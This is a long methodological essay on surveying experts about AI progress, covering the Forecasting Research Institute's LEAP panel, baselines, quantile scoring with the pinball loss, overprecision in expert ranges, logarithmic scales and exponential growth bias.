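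For some subjects, expert opinion is the only available measure. FRI asked its panel to forecast what share of the panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that AI weaknesses such as false statements or poor long-term memory were still serious. It will ask the panel whether it agrees in January 2031, and will reweight the answers if the mix of professions has changed much. The question will have a definite outcome, but that outcome will only show what experts believe, and the panel could share the same mistaken view when it forecasts and when it votes.

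titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, recommended splitting the scenario question for a similar reason. Panellists would give their probability of rapid progress directly, and separate questions that can be scored would show how good their judgment is. FRI could not score the first answer, but readers would know what it meant. Another approach is to score forecasters against their peers, usually against the group's combined forecast. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* treats this as a way to measure skill before outcomes are known. It works only as well as the crowd does, and a forecaster who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong will score badly until the outcome arrives.

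The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a panel vote again in its survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year they expected this, assuming it happened. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Splitting the question lets doubters express their doubt, which ESPAI's date questions did not, but it makes the year easy to misread. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, so her overall median date would be later than 2050.

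### When a measure stops tracking what matters

An indicator with a reliable source can still become a poor measure. The work-hours study relies on workers noticing that they are using AI. Murphy and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of Americans say they use AI products, while 99% use something with AI in it every week, such as a navigation app. If generative AI likewise becomes an unnoticed part of ordinary office software, reported use could level off while actual use keeps growing.

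The work-hours indicator also misses replacement. When an AI system fully takes over a task that people used to do with its help, those hours drop out of both the count of assisted hours and the total. Suppose people work 100 hours, 30 of them with AI. If AI then takes over 20 of the assisted hours completely, people work 80 hours and use AI in 10 of them. The indicator falls from 30% to 12.5% even though AI is doing more of the work. A forecaster who expects more automation than most of the panel could therefore give a low number for 2030.

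FRI's question about private investment in AI has a different weakness. Our World in Data, which publishes the series, notes that its figures probably understate total investment because they omit investment by publicly traded companies, companies' own research budgets and the building of data centres. The series stood at about $130 billion in 2024, and the median expert expected $260 billion in 2030. If large companies come to fund most AI development from their own revenue, the series could fall short of that forecast even during a boom in AI spending.

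Surveyors can limit these problems by pairing indicators that would fail in different ways, such as assisted hours and total hours worked, and by stating in advance what will replace a discontinued series. FRI plans to repeat some questions every year, which lets it correct the wording. When it changes a measure, it should ask for forecasts of both the old and new versions for at least one round, or the effect of the new definition will look like a change in forecasters' opinions.

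### Showing the past

Once the source is chosen, FRI shows experts the indicator's values to date. They can enter quantiles by typing them or by dragging points on a chart that continues the historical series. Experts don't have to look up the current value themselves, but if the one displayed is wrong, they all see the same wrong value.

For the work-hours question, FRI gave the September 2024 share as 2.0% and described this as the average of the study's range. But the range in the background text was 1.3% to 5.4%, which averages 3.35%. The 2.0% figure came from an earlier edition of the study. A later edition widened the range to 1.6%–6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%, as the baseline for November 2024.

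The revision changes how much growth the forecasts imply. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a page on a prediction market, gives LEAP's median forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Someone who started from 2% and answered 4% for 2025 was predicting that use would double in fifteen months. From the revised baseline, the same answer implies almost no change over thirteen months. The median for 2030 implies growth of about 42% a year from the old baseline and about 28% a year from the new one.

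We can't know what the experts would have said if they had seen 4.1%, because that depends on how they reasoned. Someone who expected a ninefold rise would have answered 37% for 2030. Someone who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have answered 20%, and someone who had formed a view of 2030 without using the baseline would still have said 18%. If FRI had asked for a growth rate as well as a level, it could have told these people apart. It could also test the baseline's effect now by showing a random half of a new panel the old figure and the other half the revised one.

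Baselines can also go out of date while a survey is open. In the 2026 survey, FRI asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert's forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. An expert who gave that number in April was predicting a little more than a doubling in eight months, while one who gave it on 10 May was predicting a rise of about a tenth. Recording when each person answers would let an analyst separate these forecasts, and a surveyor could reopen the question when the baseline moves this much.

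Some baselines are too noisy to anchor a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes a question on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and reports that the top four models had each solved one problem in a subset of fifteen. A model with a true success rate of 2% would solve at least one of fifteen about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true rate of 20% would solve no more than one about a sixth of the time. The displayed score of roughly 7% is compatible with both rates, so the question should show an uncertainty range with it.

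A long, flat history can also dominate the answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists forecast average life satisfaction under slower and faster AI progress. In most groups and scenarios, the median rose only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Many respondents cited the series' stability through a financial crisis and a pandemic. This is a sensible argument because most shocks have barely moved the series, but a chart of past years contains no example of the rapid AI scenario, so panellists had to decide whether the past still applied. Showing the history to only half of them would reveal how much of their caution comes from the chart.

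### Choosing dates and quantiles

Earlier expert surveys mostly asked about periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. LEAP mixes near dates, some only a few months away, with dates as late as 2040. The near dates let FRI score forecasters soon and eventually check whether those who forecast well over one or two years have distinctive views about the long run. If they do, policymakers will still have to assume that short-range skill carries over, because nobody can check the 2040 forecasts until 2040.

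Even the nearest date has to be far enough away for the indicator to change measurably. If the study's figure moves by a percentage point whenever its method changes, accuracy on a question about growth over the next six months is mostly luck. Asking about several dates also shows the shape of the path an expert expects. The medians of 4%, 8% and 18% imply that the figure doubles in the two years to 2027 and then grows by a factor of 2.25 over the next three years. Annual growth therefore slows from about 41% to about 31%, while the yearly rise in percentage points gets larger.

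Each extra date or quantile adds work. Three dates and three quantiles make nine numbers for one indicator, so a survey of six such questions would require 54. FRI limits the work by asking for the middle half of each expert's distribution, which loses information about extremes. An expert whose 75% quantile for 2030 is 28% gives a one-in-four chance to higher values, but her answers don't show whether she thinks 60% is plausible or nearly impossible. To combine forecasts, FRI fits a smooth curve through the three points and warns that the result may be unreliable in the tails.

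The choice of quantiles should depend on who will use the forecast. An electricity planner may need the 90% or 95% quantile, because building too little capacity costs more than building too much. Extreme quantiles are harder to check, though. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten questions, about five outcomes will fall outside her middle 50% ranges, but on average only 0.5 will exceed her 95% quantiles. Giving a 95% quantile also requires experts to imagine rare outcomes, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

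### Checking the answers

An expert's quantiles must be in order. If she gives 20% of hours as her 25% quantile and 15% as her median, she has said the share is less likely to be below 20% than below 15%, which is impossible. LEAP's survey software rejects such answers, and FRI deletes any that get through when experts later edit their forecasts. FRI also moves values outside the possible range, such as 110% of work hours, to the nearest limit.

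Other checks depend on the indicator. One LEAP question asks for the best score any AI system has achieved on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best score was 19% at the time and a record cannot fall, so FRI raised lower forecasts to 19%. For the same reason, each of an expert's quantiles for a record must be at least as high in 2030 as in 2027. The share of work hours can fall, so applying this rule to it would remove valid forecasts of a decline.

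Murphy and colleagues report that these checks changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts. That figure probably understates how often people were confused, because the software had already rejected answers whose numbers were out of order, and people may have reordered their numbers without rethinking them. A surveyor can catch more confusion by restating each answer as a probability. If an expert gives 28% as her 75% quantile, the software could display, "You think there is a one-in-four chance that the share will be above 28%." If that surprises her, she has misunderstood the format.

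FRI also removed people who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and whose written reasons for their forecasts averaged fewer than ten words. It required both because some experts finish quickly for a good reason, such as skipping questions on which they have inside information. The rule excluded two experts and 35 members of the public.

### Paying for accuracy

FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and offers further prizes for accuracy. A prize helps only if the scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe. For quantiles, FRI uses the **pinball loss**, also called the S-score. Let τ be the probability attached to the quantile, q the value the expert reports and x the outcome. The penalty is

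L(q, x) = τ(x − q) if x ≥ q, and

L(q, x) = (1 − τ)(q − x) if x < q.

A lower penalty is better. If an expert's 75% quantile for work hours is 28% and the outcome is 40%, she was 12 points too low, and her penalty is 0.75 × 12 = 9. If the outcome is 20%, she was 8 points too high, and her penalty is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Each point of underestimation adds three times as much to the penalty as a point of overestimation, which suits a 75% quantile because she expects the outcome to stay below it three times out of four.

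Suppose her other two quantiles match the panel's medians. Her full score adds the three penalties.

| Quantile | Her report | Penalty if the outcome is 40% | Penalty if the outcome is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 0.25 × 31 = 7.75 | 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 |
| 50% | 18% | 0.50 × 22 = 11 | 0.50 × 2 = 1 |
| 75% | 28% | 0.75 × 12 = 9 | 0.25 × 8 = 2 |
| Total | | 27.75 | 5.75 |

To see why honesty is her best strategy, suppose she considers raising q by a tiny amount d. Write F(q) for the probability she gives to outcomes below q. With probability F(q) the outcome is below q, and the change costs her (1 − τ)d. With probability 1 − F(q) it is above, and the change saves her τd. The expected change in her penalty is

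(1 − τ)d × F(q) − τd × (1 − F(q)) = d × (F(q) − τ).

Raising q lowers her expected penalty while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) exceeds τ, so her best report is the value where F(q) = τ, which is her true quantile. For example, if she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be below 31%, reporting 31% as her 75% quantile is too high. Each extra point there adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 to her expected penalty and removes 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.

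The meaning of a single best estimate also depends on the scoring rule. FRI scores such estimates by squared error, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their mean. Under the pinball loss for the 50% quantile, they should report their median. The mean and median can be far apart, as they were for the expert who expected a unanimous vote on the rapid scenario. If a question asks for "your best estimate" without naming the rule, experts have to guess which of the two to report.

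These guarantees hold when rewards rise in proportion to the score. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few can encourage more extreme forecasts, since a typical forecast rarely wins. Rewards for distant dates also arrive too late to motivate many people, which is another reason to include nearer dates. FRI adjusts scores for each question's difficulty and scale before awarding prizes, because otherwise a question measured in billions of dollars would far outweigh one measured in percentages. It also gives prizes for well-argued written reasons, which it can judge immediately.

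### Quantiles or thresholds?

The pinball loss rewards truthful answers, but it doesn't help people who find the format confusing. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) develops ways to reward truthful quantile estimates, but leaves open how accurate those estimates can be and whether training would improve them. Experiments comparing formats have had mixed results.

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that gives a known chance of winning. In one method, the chance on the wheel was fixed and participants found the value of an uncertain quantity that matched it, as in a level question. In the other, the value was fixed and participants found the matching probability, as in a threshold question. The fixed-value method had a slight but consistent advantage. Its answers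 were more often in a logically possible order, and the quantiles estimated from them were more accurate and precise. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

A larger study favours quantiles on a different measure. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of which included forecasting. The questions came in five sets of six, although the abstract counts 36. One question was about the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on 31 May 2024. In the quantile format, people gave values for probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the other format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". Adding up those percentages gives the probability that the rate falls below each of four thresholds, so both formats describe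 the same distribution.

Participants answered two of the sets in both the first and the fifth survey, with the formats reversed. Zhu and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently each format separated good forecasters from bad ones. Alpha is high when people who do well on some questions in a set also do well on the others. It was higher for quantiles in all ten comparisons, ranging from 0.54 to 0.76, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for probabilities. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth for quantiles, and 17% for probabilities.

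Simulations in the same study suggest why. Scores in the probability format bunch together when the outcome falls where everyone expected. When it falls far from there, only poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities on the right range can receive a perfect score. Ranges also discard detail, because rates of 96 and 150 both count as "95 or more". Quantile scores change with every unit of error, so each question reveals more about the forecaster.

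The study measures how reliably the scores identify skilled people, and the two formats used different scoring rules, so the result doesn't show that quantile forecasts were more accurate. Some participants also gave quantiles that were out of order. Zhu and colleagues show examples in which the numbers ran from high to low, and others in which they rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if the person were drawing how likely each outcome was. They don't report how common such answers were, but errors and signs of confusion were more frequent in the quantile format. If the same people were confused every time, their consistently bad scores would raise the measured reliability. Repeating the analysis without these people would show how much of the quantile format's advantage remains.

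In both studies, people made more logical errors when asked for quantiles. Abbas and colleagues used wheels and individual comparisons, while Zhu and colleagues used online forms, so the weakness probably doesn't depend on one interface. Threshold formats require somebody to choose the thresholds, and that choice can shift the answers. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) found in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* that the same American households gave different inflation forecasts when they assigned probabilities to ranges than when they answered questions about scenarios.

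Quantiles are the better choice for a panel like LEAP, which aims to identify good forecasters and can explain the format to people who return every month. A one-time survey of the public leaves less time to explain the format, so asking about a few thresholds may work better. In either case, asking a random part of the sample in the other format takes little extra work and would show whether the two formats elicit the same beliefs.

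## Why experts' ranges are too narrow, and how the scale changes them

An expert answering a quantile question must decide how far apart to put her low and high values, and most people put them too close together. Psychologists call this **overprecision**. If the expert on AI-assisted work hours gave many 80% ranges and only half contained the outcome, she would be overprecise, even if her medians were accurate.

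Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overprecision from overestimation, which is thinking you performed better than you did, and from overplacement, which is thinking you did better relative to others than you did. They gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 questions on average but placed themselves too low relative to others. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, so a panel that is humble about its own expertise can still give ranges that are too narrow.

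### Hit rates among students and specialists

Researchers measure overprecision with the **hit rate**, the share of a person's ranges that contain the true value. Estimating it requires many judgments with known answers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of 2,000 national security officials, explains that real decisions seldom supply these because important events are rare, officials rarely put numbers on their uncertainty, and the most important judgments are often secret. Many experiments therefore use questions whose answers researchers can look up.

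In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. When people gave a single range that they were 80% sure of, it contained the answer 39% of the time. Earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite found that 90% ranges contained the answer 30% to 50% of the time.

People's ranges contain the true answer more often when they know more about the question. Moore and Healy's students divided 100% among the eleven possible scores on each quiz, for themselves and for another participant chosen at random, and earned more for accurate probabilities. For each answer, Moore and Healy found the range of scores that came closest to holding 90% of the probability. These ranges contained the actual score 73.1% of the time overall, but only 55.1% before the students had seen the quiz and 85.6% just after they had taken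 it. Someone forecasting 2030 is like a student who hasn't seen the quiz. The students also learned their true scores after every quiz, yet their ranges were too narrow in every round, so feedback alone may not correct the ranges of a panel that answers monthly.

The widths were still informative, since students who gave wider ranges for their own scores tended to be further off, with a correlation of 0.54. An analyst who finds that a panel's ranges are too narrow should therefore widen them all by the same factor, because the differences in width partly reflect who knows less.

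Specialists also give ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and university students about the IT industry and the students' university. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but the ranges were also narrower, which lowered it. The two effects cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident. On this evidence, a survey of AI researchers should produce better medians than a survey of the public, but not more trustworthy ranges.

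The largest collection of ranges from working experts also shows that they are too narrow. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) uses 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities in their own fields whose true values are known. If the experts had been calibrated, 5% of the true values would have fallen below their lowest quantile and 5% above their highest, but the actual shares were larger at both ends.

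In a study whose answers Nane and Cooke print in full, 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 test questions before judging how much melting ice would add to sea level. Of their 320 ranges, 173 contained the true value, 19 had it exactly on the edge, and 128 missed it. Calibrated experts would have missed about 32. One expert missed one question, and another missed 12 of the 16.

The experts shared some of their misses. On one question, the true value was above the 95% quantile of 14 of the 20 experts. Differences between questions account for 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, and differences between experts account for less than 2%. Recruiting more people with the same training would not have revealed the shared error. This may be an extreme case, though, because *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) finds across a larger set of expert data that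 whether a 90% range contains the true value is much less dependent between experts than how close the median is to it.

### What keeps the ranges narrow

One proposed mechanism is **anchoring**. An expert starts from her best guess and moves outwards until the values begin to look implausible, which happens too soon. If her best guess for AI-assisted hours in 2030 is 18%, then 28% already seems far from it.

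Another concerns memory. Moore and Healy credit Hansson, Juslin and Winman with showing that limits on memory cause some of the overprecision in interval questions. Suppose an expert judges how far a technology can spread in five years by recalling a few earlier ones, and takes the slowest and fastest as her limits. Write n for the number of cases she recalls, and suppose the new technology comes from the same population. Each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the slowest and equally likely to be the fastest, so the new one falls outside her range with probability

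2 / (n + 1).

If an expert's range runs from the lowest to the highest of four remembered cases, a new case has a 40% chance of falling outside it, even if the four are a random sample. A range that feels to her as if it covers everything therefore has a hit rate of 60%. She would need 19 cases to reach 90%. Real memories probably give a lower hit rate, because successful products are easier to recall than failed ones.

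People also barely widen their ranges when asked for more confidence, as Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. When people who had given 90% ranges were asked how sure they were of them, they said closer to 50%. So a range that is too narrow is partly a misreport, and the expert may know better than her numbers suggest. She may also be trying to be useful. A forecast that AI will assist between 1% and 95% of work hours would almost certainly be right, but it would be too wide to help a planner.

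*Wide of the Mark*, however, finds that people's distributions are too wide for chance events with known odds. The findings may conflict because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, cites research in which people reason differently about an event they see as one of a class, like a coin flip, and about a single fact they don't know. Forecasts of AI indicators involve both. The sampling error in a survey of workers resembles the coin flip, while whether AI agents will be reliable enough for most offices by 2030 is closer to the unknown fact. The trivia experiments are probably a better guide to the second kind of uncertainty, which is also the larger source of doubt in a long-range forecast.

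### Quantities without a ceiling

Most trivia answers have a familiar size, but AI revenue, the computing power used in training and the length of task an AI system can finish have no upper limit and can change tenfold within a few years. What counts as a wide range for these quantities depends on whether the expert thinks in differences or ratios.

Two experts might both give a best guess of 100. If one is unsure by plus or minus 50, their range is 50 to 150. If the other is unsure by a factor of two in either direction, their range is 50 to 200. The table's values come from treating each range as an 80% range and fitting a bell curve to it, on the ordinary scale for the first expert and on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal ratios, for the second.

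| | Plus or minus 50 | Times or divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 50 to 150 | 50 to 200 |
| 95% quantile | 164 | 243 |
| Chance of more than 200 | 0.5% | 10% |

The two experts' medians and lower limits are similar, yet one considers a doubling about twenty times as likely as the other does. The gap between such experts grows with their uncertainty. If the median is 100, an expert who thinks in differences can't go beyond plus or minus 100 without predicting a negative quantity, so her upper limit can't pass 200. An expert who thinks in ratios and is unsure by a factor of ten gives a range of 10 to 1,000.

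Ratios suit quantities that grow by a percentage. Suppose the longest task that an AI system can reliably finish takes a person 3 hours, close to METR's result of May 2026, and an expert thinks this length will double every six months, give or take two months. After two years, the length would be 48 hours with six-month doublings, 24 hours with eight-month doublings and 192 hours with four-month doublings. The slow case is 24 hours below the middle one, while the fast case is 144 hours above it. If the expert gives a range of 24 to 72 hours because it is symmetric around 48, she unintentionally excludes the fast case, on top of any tendency to underestimate growth.

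In principle, the scale of the answer form shouldn't affect an expert's quantiles. The logarithm preserves order, so the value with 75% of her probability below it is the same on an ordinary axis and a logarithmic one. Any difference between answers on the two axes would be an effect of the form. LEAP could measure this effect because its experts can set their quantiles by dragging points on a chart. Equal drags up and down from the median add and subtract the same amount on an ordinary axis, but multiply and divide by the same factor on a logarithmic one. The top of an ordinary chart may also look like the limit of what is reasonable. FRI could assign half of the panel to each axis for a question about investment or task length and compare the upper quantiles.

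The scale also affects how analysts measure errors. Nane and Cooke compute each expert's average error as a proportion of the true value. It was at least twice the true value for 200 of the 526 experts, and more than a million times the true value for one, because dividing by a true value close to zero produces a huge number. On this measure, a positive guess that is too low can't be more than 100% off, but there is no limit for a guess that is too high. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors of expert point forecasts have very fat tails, meaning that very large errors are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. In his simulations, averages of numbers drawn from such distributions may never settle on a stable value, however many are added. Measuring errors as ratios, so that 50 and 200 are equally far from 100, greatly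 reduces the influence of the largest errors.

### Scores that stop at 100%

An expert whose median forecast for a benchmark score is 90% has ten points of room above it and ninety below, so a range of plus or minus 15 points would go past 100%. Multiplying the score by two would also go past 100%, but she can apply the factor of two to the failure rate instead. A median score of 90% means that the best system fails on 10% of the problems, and a factor of two either way gives failure rates of 5% to 20%, or scores of 80% to 95%.

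The ceiling also makes forecasters look better calibrated than they are. If a score must lie between 95% and 100%, a range of 94% to 100% can't miss, so a high hit rate on several such questions isn't evidence of good judgment. A range of the same width in the middle of the scale would be a much stronger claim. To test whether a panel is overprecise, surveyors should therefore score mainly the benchmarks that still have room to move.

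The share of work hours also has a ceiling, though a distant one. LEAP's median quantiles for 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%, so the outer values lie nine points below the middle and ten above. This looks like thinking in differences, since a factor of two around 18% would have reached 36%. But a share can't double indefinitely, and an expert could instead apply the factor of two to the odds, which are 18 assisted hours to 82 unassisted ones. That gives a range from about 10% to about 30%, close to the panel's. These are medians across many people, so they don't show how any one of them reasoned. A fairly balanced range may be sensible for a quantity of this kind, but it would be a warning sign for computing power.

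### Questions that widen the range

The simplest remedy is to ask for each end of the range separately. Soll and Klayman asked for a single 80% range and also for two separate limits, one value that the person was 90% sure was too low and another that she was 90% sure was too high. The two limits together form an 80% range, so the two methods are logically equivalent. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that people were less overconfident with two limits, and their hit rate rose from 39% to 57%. A likely reason is that each limit sends the person back to memory for a new set of cases. LEAP already gets some of this benefit because it asks for each quantile separately.

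Speirs-Bridge and co-authors went further and let the expert choose the confidence level. Their four-step format asks for

1. the lowest realistic value,
2. the highest realistic value,
3. the best guess, and
4. how confident the expert is that her range contains the true value.

The order works against anchoring, because the expert commits to the limits before she states a best guess. The fourth step addresses Teigen and Jørgensen's finding, since she states her own confidence in the range instead of fitting a range to a percentage she doesn't really use. The abstract by Speirs-Bridge and co-authors, quoted in Overcoming Bias's *How To Survey Confidence*, gives a hit rate of 68.1% for 80% ranges, which is an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points, with a margin from 3.5 to 20.3. They call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies asked different people different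 questions, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

When experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts have to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. A common rule for turning a 50% range into an 80% range multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/50, or 1.6. Suppose an expert estimates some measure of computing power with a low of 20, a best guess of 100 and a high of 500, and is 50% confident in that range. The rule produces a range from −28 to 740, and the lower limit is impossible. Stretching the ratios instead gives roughly 8 to 1,300. The factor of 1.6 is also too small if her beliefs follow a bell curve, which would require 1.9. The conversion can therefore bring back some of the overprecision that was removed by letting experts choose their confidence levels.

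The IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again, uses the four-step format for quantities and has brought it to AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows this protocol and describes each input as a most likely value with a confidence interval. It calculates risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that the whole chain of events succeeds, times the harm. When several input ranges are too narrow, multiplying the inputs makes the range for the result too narrow by an even larger factor. Suppose the 90% range for each of three independent inputs should be a factor of four either way, but the experts give a factor of two. If the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, the combined range will be a factor of about 3.3 either way when it should be about 11. Murray and colleagues do not claim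 that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, which many AI indicators are meant to track.

### Covering every value, and briefing the experts

Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed bins as a remedy for overprecision. As in the probability format that Zhu and colleagues tested, the expert divides 100% among bins that cover every possible value, so she can't ignore the extremes. An analyst then derives the range from her answers. In his doctoral dissertation, Haran had the same participants use this format, ordinary 90% ranges, and separate estimates of the 5% and 95% quantiles. Ranges from the bins contained the true value significantly more often than those from either alternative. The bins still did better in a further experiment that varied their number and the span they covered.

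For a quantity with no ceiling and a best guess of 100, equal-width bins from 0 to 200 would put everything above a doubling into "200 or more". Bins that each double the last, such as 25 to 50, 50 to 100 and 100 to 200, cover a much wider range with the same number of bins. People may also spread some probability over every bin just because it is there. That would raise the hit rate without better judgment, so the surveyor needs a score that penalises width as well as misses, such as the pinball loss.

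The measured effects are easier to compare as range widths. If a person's errors follow a bell curve centred on her best guess, her hit rate determines the ratio of her ranges' width to the correct width. The table gives this ratio for the experiments that report hit rates.

| Format | Confidence | Hit rate | Width as a share of what calibration requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 39% | 40% |
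| Two separate limits (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 57% | 62% |
| Four steps (Speirs-Bridge and co-authors) | 80% | 68.1% | 78% |
| Every possible score, before the quiz (Moore and Healy) | 90% | 55.1% | 46% |
| Every possible score, after the quiz (Moore and Healy) | 90% | 85.6% | 89% |

The two rows from Soll and Klayman come closest to a clean comparison. The last two rows use the same format, much like the bins, and the ranges become nearly twice as wide once people have taken the quiz. No wording in the table helps as much as the quiz. People who haven't taken it give ranges about half as wide as they should be, even when the form makes them consider every outcome.

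Briefings are meant to supply some of the missing knowledge. In a pilot study of technology forecasts by Savage and co-authors (2021), forecasters who received material on factors outside the technology itself, such as policy, economics and social change, gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This fits the account based on memory, since the briefing adds cases that an engineer might not recall. For AI-assisted work hours, it might cover a recession, a change in liability law or a security failure that leads large employers to ban the tools. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow, and we can't tell whether they were until the outcomes are known. A long list of dangers could also move the median, so the surveyor should check whether both ends of the range moved or only one.

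### What LEAP's quantiles leave out

LEAP asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which give a 50% range, while most of the experiments above used 80% or 90% ranges. Overprecision may be milder for 50% ranges. If people give about the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, that range will be much too narrow for 90% and closer to right for 50%. In a comment on *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated*, its author reports hearing from Don Moore, the psychologist behind several of these studies, about unpublished findings that 20% ranges are too wide. This is secondhand, and Moore and Healy found overprecision in their own data even at 50%. The resolved LEAP questions are a better test.

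Fitting two curves to the same forecast shows why FRI warns that its fits may be unreliable in the tails. Suppose the median forecast for the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030 is 18%, and the 75% quantile is 28%. A bell curve on the ordinary scale that passes through both points puts the 95% quantile at 42% and gives a 1.5% chance that the share will exceed half. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale through the same points puts the 95% quantile at 53% and gives a chance of about 6%. The panel's 25% quantile of 9% is closer to the 8% implied by the ordinary curve than to the roughly 12% implied by the logarithmic one. But the ordinary curve also gives an 11% chance to an impossible negative share, and we can't infer from a value below the median how fast the probabilities shrink above 28%. The difference between 1.5% and 6% would matter to someone preparing for rapid automation,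 and it depends largely on the analyst's choice of curve.

Asking for 5% and 95% quantiles as well would add the ranges that people judge worst. A simpler addition is one threshold question per indicator, such as the probability that the share will exceed 50% at the end of 2030, which FRI could ask a random half of the panel. If some experts answer about 1% and others with the same three quantiles answer about 10%, the panel disagrees about the tail in a way that its current forecasts don't show.

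## Judging rates of change: exponential growth bias

An expert's range can be too low as well as too narrow. Many AI indicators have grown exponentially for years, meaning at a roughly constant percentage rate. For example, the computing power used to train the largest models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. People tend to underestimate how far such growth will go, which is called **exponential growth bias**. Economists have studied it mainly in savers and borrowers, who misjudge compound interest, and in 2020 researchers also studied it in forecasts of infections.

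### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly readings of an index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for the value five years later. Each reading is about 2.7 times the one before, so if the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Sagaria concluded that people apply a constant growth factor but choose one that is far too small. Timmers and Wagenaar restate this model in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the index is e^(bx) in year x, the correct yearly factor is e^b, but participants behaved as if it were αe^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they take into account and α is their general willingness to give large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. If α and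 b both equal 1, a person who sees numbers multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and so predicts that the index will grow from 148 to about 400 in five years.

But more than one rule can produce the same five numbers. The psychologist G. V. Jones suggested that people fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers of x, which also passes through all five but climbs more slowly afterwards. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and uses it to illustrate how easily experienced researchers themselves underestimate exponential dynamics.

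Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, tested Jones's idea on 128 psychology students. All of them saw the same stretches of the same curves, shown as three, five or seven readings. The simplest polynomial climbs faster when it has to pass through more points, so if Jones is right, more readings should produce higher answers. The table covers the series from 3 to 148. I calculated the students' typical answers from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to them.

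| Readings shown | Simplest polynomial | Students' typical answer | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 | 8,100 |

Jones's account fits the answers people gave when they saw three readings, but it predicts that answers would rise with more readings, and they fell. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring readings, which shrink as the readings get closer together. If so, a panel like LEAP might give higher forecasts when shown a chart with one point a year than when shown one with a point a month. FRI would have to test this, because results from students who had 20 seconds per problem are weak evidence about experts who take several minutes.

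### How the error grows with time

The economists Stango and Zinman use a simpler model with one parameter, θ. A quantity that grows at rate r per period is (1 + r)^t times as large after t periods. A biased person perceives it as

(1 + r)^((1 − θ)t)

times as large. With θ = 0 she is accurate, and with θ = 1 she perceives no growth at all.

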